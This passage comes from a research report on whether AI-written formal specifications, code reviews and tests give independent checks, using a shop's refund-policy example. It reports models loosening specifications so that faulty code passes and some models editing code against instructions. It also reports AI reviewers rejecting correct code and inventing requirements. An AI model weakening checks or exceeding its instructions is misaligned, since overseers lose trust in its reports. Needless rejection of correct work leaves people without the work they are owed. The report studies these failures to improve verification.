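| Postcondition too loose | Any position that contains the number will do | It accepts position 3 for 20, though the leftmost is 1 |

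A postcondition that is too loose lets faulty code pass. A precondition that is too strict does too, because the proof covers only the inputs the precondition accepts. If the precondition rules out repeated numbers, a search program could crash on every list with repeats and still have a valid proof. A postcondition that is too strict or a precondition that is too loose mostly makes correct code fail, which wastes time but doesn't put a faulty program into use.

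A useless specification can get a perfect score if the tests check only outputs. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed such a specification as an extreme case in *Beyond Type-checking*. Its postcondition accepted all the correct outputs in the tests and rejected all the incorrect ones, but its precondition accepted none of the inputs that the program had to handle. The researchers don't know how often models write such specifications.

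### Specifications for 903 faulty programs

Wang and colleagues tested how models write specifications when the code they are given is wrong. They used 1,403 short C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models received the requirement and one program at a time, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met its specification.

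| Model | Valid ACSL specifications for the 903 faulty programs | Faulty programs that passed | Misled | Weak | Faithful, as a share of 903 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 | 48 | 35 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 | 36 | 33 | 24% |

Whichever model wrote the specifications, Wang and colleagues could classify one as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. GPT-5.5 produced many more valid specifications than the other models, and far fewer of them let faulty code through, but its share of faithful specifications was almost the same. Most of the remaining specifications made verification fail, but often for a bad reason, such as a false claim about the requirement.

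When faulty code passed, the specification was more often misled than weak. This was true of 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases. But the total of 33 is more reliable than the division into 27 and 6, which comes from an automatic classification. That method ran each program on up to 40 contest tests with the specification switched on as a runtime check. On a sample of 150, its labels agreed only moderately with human judgments (Cohen's kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

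GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications is probably higher than 26%. The method couldn't classify 303 of its specifications, often because they were too complex to run, and if all of those were faithful, the share would be 60%. The count of faulty programs that passed is unaffected, because none of the unclassified specifications accepted one. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning mode to get concise answers, so a company that leaves it on might get better results.

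### What a successful proof is worth

The same study included 500 correct programs, so we can estimate how much a successful proof should increase confidence that a program is correct. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published pass rates using Bayes' rule.

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Chance that a passing program is faulty, if half of all programs are | The same, if a tenth are |
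|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% | 5.2% |

When GPT-5.5 writes the specification, a proof against it reduces the chance of a fault from 50% to 13%, which supports the view that an imperfect specification is usually better than none. With GPT-5.4-mini the chance is still 39%, so a proof against its specification is weak evidence that the code is correct. Both figures are much higher than people normally expect for code described as "formally verified".

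The pass rates for faulty code were also low partly because few programs passed at all. GPT-5.5's specifications never let through a faulty program with nested loops, but only 5 of 172 correct ones passed. In programs with no branches or loops, where proofs are easy, 29 of GPT-5.4-mini's 67 valid specifications let faulty code through. A refund rule that compares two numbers is closer to these programs than to the ones with nested loops. If verifiers and models improve until most correct programs pass, faulty programs may also pass more often when their specifications repeat their errors.

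Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in English what is true at each step of a program and then decides whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5 it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of faulty ones, on a subset of the problems. The formal method therefore let through fewer faulty programs but rejected three quarters of the correct ones. (The paper reports a worse error rate for the formal method because it counts the rejection of a faulty program as a success only if the specification was also faithful.)

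### Copying from the code

Models wrote passing specifications more often when they could see the code. On the 500 correct programs, 22.7% of specifications passed when the models saw only the code. The share fell to 18.5% when they also saw the requirement, and to 9.3% when they saw the requirement and the function's name and inputs but not the rest of the code.

The problem of counting the cells in a rhombus of order n shows why. The rhombus is built from a single cell by repeatedly adding all the neighboring cells, and the program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given both the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition that described the step-by-step growth, and Frama-C couldn't prove that this leads to the formula. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. But that proof would succeed even if the formula were wrong, because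 the postcondition only repeats what the code returns.

Earlier studies had found signs that AI-written specifications repeat the code's errors. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), models became worse at recognizing a correct test assertion when the code was faulty. One model rejected a correct expected value because the method was "expected to return -2", a number that came from the faulty code. *Seeking Specifications* (2025) argues that specifications that repeat the code's errors can make people overconfident, since they formalize a bug without revealing it.

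*Specify What?* (2024) reports contrary evidence. When a model had worked out what a program was for, often from a function's name, it tended to write a specification for that purpose even if the code contradicted it. Some models corrected the code, although their instructions forbade it. In the newer study, Wang and colleagues gave models less help from names by renaming each program's main function "__solve", but they did provide the full requirement, which should be a better guide than any name.

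### Why repair can make a specification worse

Many tools let a model revise its specification after a failed proof. This works well if the code is correct, but suppose the shop uses such a tool on its faulty refund policy:

1. The model writes that approved refunds to one customer never exceed 200 in a day.
2. The verifier can't prove this, because the policy approves ten refunds of 199.
3. The error message identifies the clause that failed. It contains no information about whether the clause or the policy is at fault.
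4. The model may change only the specification, so it loosens the clause and tries again.
5. The proof succeeds once the clause says that each refund is below 200, and the tool stops.

The tool has now turned a faithful specification into a misled one. Wang and colleagues built RULER to avoid this. RULER's model works out the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone before it looks at the code. If an AI judge then considers the specification faithful, it can stop the revisions even though the proof is still failing.

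Across the three models, RULER raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5 benefited least. Its count of faithful specifications rose from 235 to 256 when it considered the requirement first, then fell to 251 with up to three rounds of repair. The drop of five could easily be chance, but GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after the first round and then declined, which fits the explanation that the model was unable to stop repairing at the right point.

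The shop could go further and freeze the precondition and postcondition before any model sees the code. A second model could then read the code and write only the helper statements a verifier needs, such as what stays true on each pass through a loop. These statements can help prove the frozen claim but can't weaken it, as long as the model can't add axioms. None of these studies tested this, and the pass rate of 9.3% without the code suggests that many frozen claims would be hard to prove.

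Someone would also have to enforce the freeze. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to add whatever a different verifier needed to check 303 C functions. Only 31.4% of the results verified. In about 8% of cases, the preconditions and postconditions no longer expressed the intended behavior. Companies will still want to have models do this work because it is so laborious. Verifying AWS's authorization engine took four person-years of expert work, according to Fan and colleagues.

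### Executable specifications and hostile tests

Wang and colleagues studied models that could see faulty code, but Agarwal and colleagues gave agents only a requirement, so any errors in the specification were the agents' own. The benchmark contains 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The agents wrote specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and could run Verus and read its documentation. Each had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 of computing per problem.

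To grade the specifications without expert-written answers, the researchers made them executable. A specification is normally a logical statement, such as "for every position i in the list, the number at i is not k", which a verifier can analyze but a computer can't run. They extended a feature of Verus that turns such statements into ordinary Rust code, in which "for every position" becomes a loop. For each test case, Verus first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If Verus can prove neither, the grader runs the compiled version.

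A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right result on every test. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 51.1%, and three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. The best model failed on one in ten of even the easiest problems.

Many of the tests came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors design to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. These hacks were the main source of invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which a specification should reject. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% on only the tests that a specification should accept, but its score fell to 58% when the tests it should reject were added. In one problem, the program had to divide numbers into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two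 numbers not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. The official tests cannot expose this kind of error because they contain only correct answers.

### Whether the code and the specification go wrong together

For the shop, the most dangerous case is a model that misreads a requirement and puts the same mistake into both the code and the specification. In a partial test of this, Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written an incorrect specification and asked the model to solve them in ordinary Python. It solved 153, or 82%, so most of its faulty specifications didn't come from a misunderstanding that also ruined the code.

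On the other 34 problems, the code was wrong too. At most 34 of the 187 were therefore shared misreadings, and possibly fewer, since the program and the specification may have been wrong in different ways. The study doesn't report how often GPT-5.3-Codex's code failed on problems where its specification was right, so nobody can calculate the correlation from these figures. Contest problems are also worded precisely, which makes it less likely that one misreading will affect both the program and the specification.

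In the published counts, changing models helped more than trying again. Of the 245 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex first failed, two more attempts by the same model solved 103, while Gemini and Opus between them solved 150. Part of the difference is that Gemini is better at this task. All three models failed on 95 problems, compared with about 27 if their failures had been independent. Some problems were probably hard for all three, as Eckhardt and Lee would predict.

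In practice, someone also has to recognize which of several specifications is correct. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex as a judge of its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 (26%) that tests had shown to be wrong and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed. This is a high miss rate for a check that many companies might use by default. The study didn't test judges from other model families on the same specifications, so it can't show how much of the problem came from using the same model twice.

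### Results from newer models

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest, and later ones may write better specifications. Nair and colleagues tried to measure this with GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 tasks in Lean, using four prompting methods. On one set of 189 tasks, Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of the attempts as well-formed, depending on the method, which shows only that the model writes Lean competently.

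Nair and colleagues' tests of what the specifications allowed were mostly inconclusive. Of 756 attempts, 185 passed, 469 failed and 102 produced no result. But 357 of the failures involved errors in the testing software, and for the other 112 the researchers lacked the evidence to blame the specification. The pass rate of 185 out of 756 therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded.

One of the examples also shows that the official answer can be wrong. The task was to compute the area of a triangle. Because of a misplaced condition, the benchmark's specification accepts any area unless the base is zero, so it would accept an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required 3. A benchmark that scores models by their agreement with the official answer would have counted the better specification as an error.

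### Translating the specification back into English

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that needs neither test cases nor an official answer. The obvious check, showing a model the requirement and the specification together and asking whether they match, may miss omissions because a model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to find sorting.

The claimcheck tool uses one model to translate the specification into plain English without access to the requirement. A second model compares this translation with the requirement, without access to the specification. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the specification kept everything except the last element. The first model translated this accurately, and the second flagged that the program would remove an element from the wrong end.

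The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages: Lean, Rocq, Isabelle (another proof assistant) and Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier). They made most of the unfaithful pairs by damaging correct ones, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. They also rewrote some specifications without changing their meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by detecting edits. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that a method accepts and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it rejects, so a method that accepted everything would score 50.

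| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of errors to look for and harmless rewrites to ignore | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck gained 8.2 to 9.8 points over the single call. About half of this came from the list, which claimcheck's judge also receives, so 4.2 to 6.0 points is a fairer estimate of what the two-step method adds. Compared with the single call that had the list, claimcheck improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. It caught slightly more of the unfaithful specifications in Dafny (94.5% against 92.3%) but fewer in Lean (88.4% against 95.9%), which is a real drawback for users worried about accepting an unfaithful specification.

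Another result supports keeping the two steps separate. When the first model had access to the requirement, the tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful specifications, presumably because the translations moved closer to the requirement and further from the specification.

However, claimcheck's advantage depends heavily on the judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge Amster and colleagues tried, one call that included the list already scored between 92.2 and 95.6, and claimcheck came within a point of that in every language. They used a version of claimcheck that also shows the judge the specification, and this version had been the weaker one with their usual judge. The comparison may therefore understate claimcheck's benefit, but it suggests that claimcheck will help less with better models.

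The unfaithful pairs are also easier to catch than real mistakes. In Isabelle and Rocq, more than 80% of them state the opposite of the correct claim. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier test on model-written, human-labeled Lean statements, where translating back into English did worse than asking one model directly. Nobody has yet shown that claimcheck helps with the subtle errors that models make on their own.

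### Testing the refund policy

The shop's manager could benefit from the first half of claimcheck without an AI judge. Suppose a model that has never seen the manager's instruction translates the policy's specification as "a refund-agent may issue any refund below 200". The manager wanted a daily limit and can see within a few seconds that the sentence doesn't contain one, without knowing any formal languages.

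This would probably not catch the problem of customers without accounts. A correct translation of the improved specification would be "each customer number receives at most 200 a day". Next to "refunds up to 200 a day per customer", this looks right to anyone who has forgotten that the shop issues a new number for every purchase made without an account. Executable specifications offer a way to find such errors, because the shop can run them on cases that resemble real fraud:

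| Requests on one day | What the manager wants | "Each refund is below 200" | "Each customer number gets at most 200 in total" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of 200 | Allow it | Refuses it | Allows it |
| Two refunds of 199 to one customer | Allow only the first | Allows both | Allows only the first |
| Requests for 199, −199 and 199 for one customer | Allow only the first | Allows all three | Allows all three |
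| Refunds of 199 on two purchases that one person made without an account | Allow only the first | Allows both | Allows both |

In the first row, the sample policy refuses a refund of exactly 200, though the manager asked for refunds "up to 200". The ten refunds of 199 did not expose this error. In the third row, the negative request brings the day's total back to zero, which allows another refund. Adding a precondition that amounts be positive would make the proof succeed, but the shop would be safe only if the software that unpacks requests rejects negative amounts.

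A model could write the first two tests from the manager's sentence. The last two are more likely to come from someone who has tried to cheat a refund system or has investigated people who did. Codeforces competitors submit hacks because they have a reason to break each other's programs. The shop would need to create a similar incentive, perhaps by paying outsiders for each harmful request they find that its specification allows. It could also collect such requests from its own fraud records, which do not depend on the model that wrote the policy.

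## Do AI reviews and AI-written tests count as a second check?

Models that write unfaithful specifications may still detect faults in finished code, and companies already use AI reviewers and AI-written tests to find them. Suppose one model writes the shop's gateway and another reviews it. Every reviewer misses some errors, but the independence of this review depends on whether the second model is more likely to miss errors that the first model also overlooks than errors in general.

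### When a second model helps

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured something close to this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. AI reviewers looked for the errors in 900 sessions. In some, the reviewer was Claude itself, either in the conversation that had produced the work or in a new one. In the others, it was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

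In the first run, Claude found 56 of the errors in new sessions and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, which gives these miss rates:

| Group of errors | Number | Errors GPT-5.4 missed |
|---|---|---|
| All planted errors | 150 | 86 (57%) |
| Errors Claude found | 56 | 21 (38%) |
| Errors Claude missed | 94 | 65 (69%) |

If the two had missed errors independently, all three percentages would be about 57%. The actual counts correspond to a correlation of about 0.3. GPT-5.4 still caught 29 errors that Claude had missed, while a second Claude review added only eight.

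However, part of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 145 errors that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and a mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the outside reviewers, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Song also measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. Two new Claude sessions overlapped by 52.2% on average, compared with 46.1% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 36.5% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the idea that different models notice different errors. But Flash also found fewer errors, which limits how much its findings could overlap with Claude's.

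Starting a new session made little difference. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right, was 28.6 in a new session and 27.1 in the original conversation. The two reviews found mostly the same errors. Asking for another review in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7. These results offer an aviation regulator little support for counting a new session of the author's model as independent.

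These percentages are rough. The works were in Korean, and the scoring program could credit a finding that named the right line but described the wrong problem. More importantly, Claude planted the errors on purpose. The experiment therefore compares what two reviewers overlook, and can't show how often a model misses an error caused by its own misunderstanding.

### Models reviewing their own vulnerable code

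Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, studied models' accidental errors. They gave seven models 500 security-sensitive programming tasks each, and their tool, COBALT, reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. For some of the reported vulnerabilities, COBALT found an input that would trigger the fault by using Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions.

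A typical faulty program reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2^32. If n is 2^30 + 1, the product 4n is 2^32 + 4, which the computer stores as 4. The program reserves four bytes and then tries to write more than a billion numbers into them.

In a smaller experiment, Blain and Noiseux asked five models to review their own code for vulnerabilities, using 89 programs with such proven faults. The models identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 67%, and Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own. Six conventional code-checking tools together caught only two of 90 such faults.

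This counts against the strongest form of the claim that models can't detect their own mistakes. If a model had written the overflow because it lacked the knowledge to avoid it, it would have missed it in review too. The models apparently had the knowledge and failed to use it while writing. That is also a good reason to distrust first drafts, even when the prompt asks for secure code. Explicit instructions to follow good security practice reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

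The 21% that the models missed is harder to interpret. Each model reviewed only its own code, so we can't tell whether it would have missed fewer faults in another model's code. Memory overflows are also well documented, unlike the shop's intended meaning of "200 a day". Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT. Their proofs also depend on an assumption about the hardware, since most current computers would do the multiplication above with 64 bits, and this value of n would not cause an overflow.

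A reviewer might also be lenient toward code that it recognizes as its own. *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that this leniency is mostly a preference for a certain style. When only one of two solutions had documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the documented one 84% of the time, but it still chose that one 76% of the time when other models had written both. After the researchers removed such differences in style, no model showed a significant preference for its own code. The shop could also remove them before a review with very little effort.

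### How often AI reviewers reject correct code

All 89 programs in the self-review experiment had faults, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, included correct programs as well. They took more than 700 programming tasks, paired a correct program with a faulty one for each, and asked five models whether each program met its requirement. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes or no. The fullest also asked the model to explain a rejection and fix the code. The results below are for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks:

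| Reviewer | Correct code rejected, simple prompt | Correct code rejected, full prompt | Faulty code accepted, simple prompt | Faulty code accepted, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix made every model accept faulty code less often, but also reject correct code more often. In 48% of the rejections of correct code that came with reasons, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. In another 14%, it invented a task requirement.

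Suppose one in ten changes to the gateway is faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews 100 of them with the full prompt. At the rates in the table, it would flag all or nearly all of the ten faulty changes and about 32 of the 90 correct ones, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. Someone at the shop would have to separate the false alarms from the real ones, or an agent would try to fix code that was already correct. Newer models may do better, but a high detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

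Using a different model as the reviewer introduces some new false alarms. Song attributed 9% of outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps or biases in the reviewers' training. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool in Claude's work as nonexistent.

### Tests that share the author's mistakes

Tests don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but somebody still has to choose the inputs and the expected answers. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well models do this, using 1,840 contest problems with an average of 37 wrong human submissions each. Fifty model-written tests per problem often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions, and they caught every wrong submission on fewer than 10% of the problems.

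Model-written programs also passed the model's own tests much more easily than the official ones. To find out why, Ma and colleagues plotted which tests each faulty program failed. The models' errors clustered tightly, while people's errors were widely spread. The researchers argue that AI-written tests concentrate on the failures typical of models and cover few others.

The AI-written tests the researchers examined missed human errors more often than AI errors, but they weren't good enough for AI-written code either. The researchers took AI solutions that had passed one widely used benchmark, whose tests relied partly on models, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

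Writing more tests of the same kind helps less and less. If the correlation between any two tests is ρ, then n tests are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.05, 100 tests are worth about 17, and no number of tests is worth more than 20. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, the chance that at least one does so can't exceed 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Ma and colleagues got further by giving the model correct and incorrect human solutions to learn from, which raised the share of wrong submissions that the tests exposed to 91%.

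Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, later separated the effect of seeing the code from the effect of using the same model for code and tests. They collected faulty programs by five models and asked each model to write tests for its own programs. Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone.

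Showing the model both the description and the code was almost as bad as showing it only the code, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help. Tests written from the description alone caught more faults even though, in many cases, they reached the faulty behavior less often. This suggests that their expected answers were better. As with formal specifications, a model that has seen faulty code probably copies the code's behavior.

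The 25% is still low, but Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept faults that were hard to expose. They also didn't have one model test another's programs, so the study can't show how many of the remaining 75% come from a shared misunderstanding. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that AI-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code, even with inputs known to trigger the faults and an explicit description of the right behavior.

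Human-written tests have gaps too. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, analyzed 14,320 tests by four models and found that the models, like human testers, concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual values and error handling. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 17%. The comparison favors the AI-written tests because they drew on extra context from the project, while the human-written tests were for general use.

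### Shared errors among the strongest models

Models also often make the same mistakes on general benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

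Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that researchers must allow for this before they treat agreement as a sign of shared failure.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested newer models as judges choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With an error rate of about 8%, the two-layer formula implies that when one of these judges errs, a second judge errs on the same pair about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. By the formula used above for tests, the three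 judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

Choosing strong models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between strong models and small open ones (0.07), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A majority vote that included them was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than a vote among the three strongest judges (93.3%).

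These results are a problem for Monperrus's proposal that several agents should agree before a change goes through. He also suggests training reviewers to abstain when they are unsure, but this would help only if models were unsure about the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a very small test in which GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer and tended to be confident in it.

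Judging responses is different from reviewing code, and the correlation of 0.56 may be too high. If the benchmark's official answer to a question is wrong, good judges will all appear to get that question wrong. These benchmark mistakes inflate the correlation most for accurate judges, which make few other errors. Comparisons with people are also scarce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but forecasting is even less like code review than judging responses is.

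### A reference from outside the model

In March 2026, Zietsman argued that AI review is circular unless the reviewer can compare the code with something else. A reviewer from a different model family may have different blind spots, but it has no record of what the customer asked for. Zietsman proposes an executable specification, a set of concrete examples that a computer can run. One example might require that, for a list of ten items shown five to a page, the last page contain items 6 to 10. AI reviewers would then focus on the structure of the code, which such examples don't cover.

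Zietsman tested the argument in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every attempt. It did worse when code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. In five attempts, it never noticed that a function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known values.

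The last experiment used four AI reviewers from three model families. They missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all 20 attempts. Another function had swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude's reviews defended the swapped values as correct all five times, while Gemini's caught the error all five. Adding a second model family helped with the aviation rule, which Gemini had apparently learned, but not with the medical one.

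The executable examples caught every bug, but this is weak evidence that such examples work well, because whoever planted the bugs knew where they were, so the examples could target them exactly. The reviewers' failures are more informative. The shop's refund limit is even more obscure than a medical coding rule, because the manager's intention doesn't appear in any training data.

But if a model also writes the examples and has misread "200 a day" as a limit on each refund, it might write that a customer who has already received 199 today should be allowed another 199. As with a mistaken specification, the faulty policy then passes and a correct one fails, so an AI reviewer that trusts the example will recommend changing the correct policy. Zietsman accepts that the checks confirm the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

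In *Verification Trap* (2026), models wrote programs for tasks that contained a false premise, and model-written tests selected which program to keep. About 77% of the selected programs were correct. Adding more tests from the same source raised that share by one percentage point, while a more independent auditor, which didn't rely on the premise, raised it by nearly five.

An outside reference therefore has to come from outside the model's interpretation as well as from outside the code. For the ten refunds of 199, the choice of reference matters more than the choice of reviewer:

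| What the reviewer compares the policy with | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the policy | The policy looks sensible, unless the reviewer happens to ask about a daily limit |
| A specification by a model that misread the manager | The policy passes |
| The manager's own sentence | The reviewer objects if it reads "200 a day" correctly |
| Examples the manager wrote | The policy fails if any example has two refunds on one day |

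The third row has some experimental support. Konstantinou and colleagues also tested deliberately vague or incomplete task descriptions, and models still wrote better tests from these than from the code. The shop should therefore give reviewers and testers the manager's original words, not a specification a model derived from them.

The fourth row would take the manager a few minutes. The earlier test case, two refunds of 199 to one customer, would expose the faulty policy, though customers without accounts could still get past it.

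## What has failed in verified and AI-written security software

Released programs, unlike experiments with planted bugs and contest problems, can show where faults end up in software that people rely on, if researchers publish the faulty code and some record of who wrote it. The most detailed case is a dispute over two cryptographic libraries. People appear to have written the faulty parts, so the case shows how verified software fails even when AI isn't involved.

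### A counter without a proof

The company Cryspen specializes in formally verified cryptography. Its library libcrux includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, both designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Another of its libraries, hpke-rs, encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of these had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were inside the verification boundary, in specifications and proofs.

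Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes one of the nine, a counter in the hpke-rs library. The library numbers the messages it encrypts and uses each number to make a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. It stored the count as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed about 4.3 billion, and compared it with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. Rust's debug builds stop the program when a count passes its maximum, but in release builds, which people run, the count silently returned to zero and the nonces repeated. With AES-GCM, a common encryption method, an attacker could then recover the key that authenticates messages and forge new ones.

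A service that sends 1,000 messages a second under one key would reach this point in about 50 days, though most applications probably never send that many. The fix took one line.

Kobeissi has an interest in the dispute because he works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptography and has since released a rival to hpke-rs. But the code is public, so others can check his findings.

### Cryspen's reply and the record of HACL*

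Bhargavan (2026), chief research scientist at Cryspen, responded for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agreed that verified libraries have bugs, and said the bugs repeatedly turn up in the unverified code that connects a library to particular processors or to other programs. He had written one of these bugs himself. Some processors lack an instruction that libcrux uses for hashing, and his substitute for it gave wrong results. Cryspen ran standard test vectors, but the machines he tested on had the instruction, so the tests never ran the substitute.

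Bhargavan's main evidence was HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its 245,000 lines of verified code generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C, equal to 1.3% of the generated code, have no proofs. Over nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified lines. This supports the prediction that failures are rare inside the verification boundary, although Bhargavan helped build the library and doesn't say how many bugs were in the unverified lines.

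Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and said he would be very interested to hear of one.

### Errors in the specification

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and a false claim in a proof.

The first error concerns numbers that ML-KEM has compressed to d bits and has to expand again. The standard expands a number y to 3329·y/2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program that can only round down gets the same result by first adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1):

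(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

Cryspen's specification always added 1,664. That is the right amount for compression, which divides by 3,329, and the author had apparently used it for both functions. The results are clearly wrong:

| d | y | Result under the standard | Result under Cryspen's specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
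| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly when it claims that every input gives a wrong result at each of the five values of d it lists. At d = 11, only about 31% of inputs give a wrong result, because the two constants differ by 640 and the divisor is 2,048.

The second error was in encryption. ML-KEM does part of its arithmetic on a transformed version of its data and has to reverse the transformation before adding ordinary data. The specification omitted the reversal in one place. The false claim in the proof was that certain 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, fit in a single bit.

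The running program was correct in all three places, so it didn't meet the incorrect specification. A sound checker would have rejected any proof that it did, and attempting the proofs would have exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software argues instead that finishing the proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. But the program did not share the specification's error, and the shop needs that independence.

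The errors survived because nobody ran the checks. Cryspen wrote its proofs in F*, a language for verified programs, but its build settings made F* accept the relevant modules without checking them. The documentation still marked those modules as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that all the code must be reverified for every proposed change, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled the slowest proofs.

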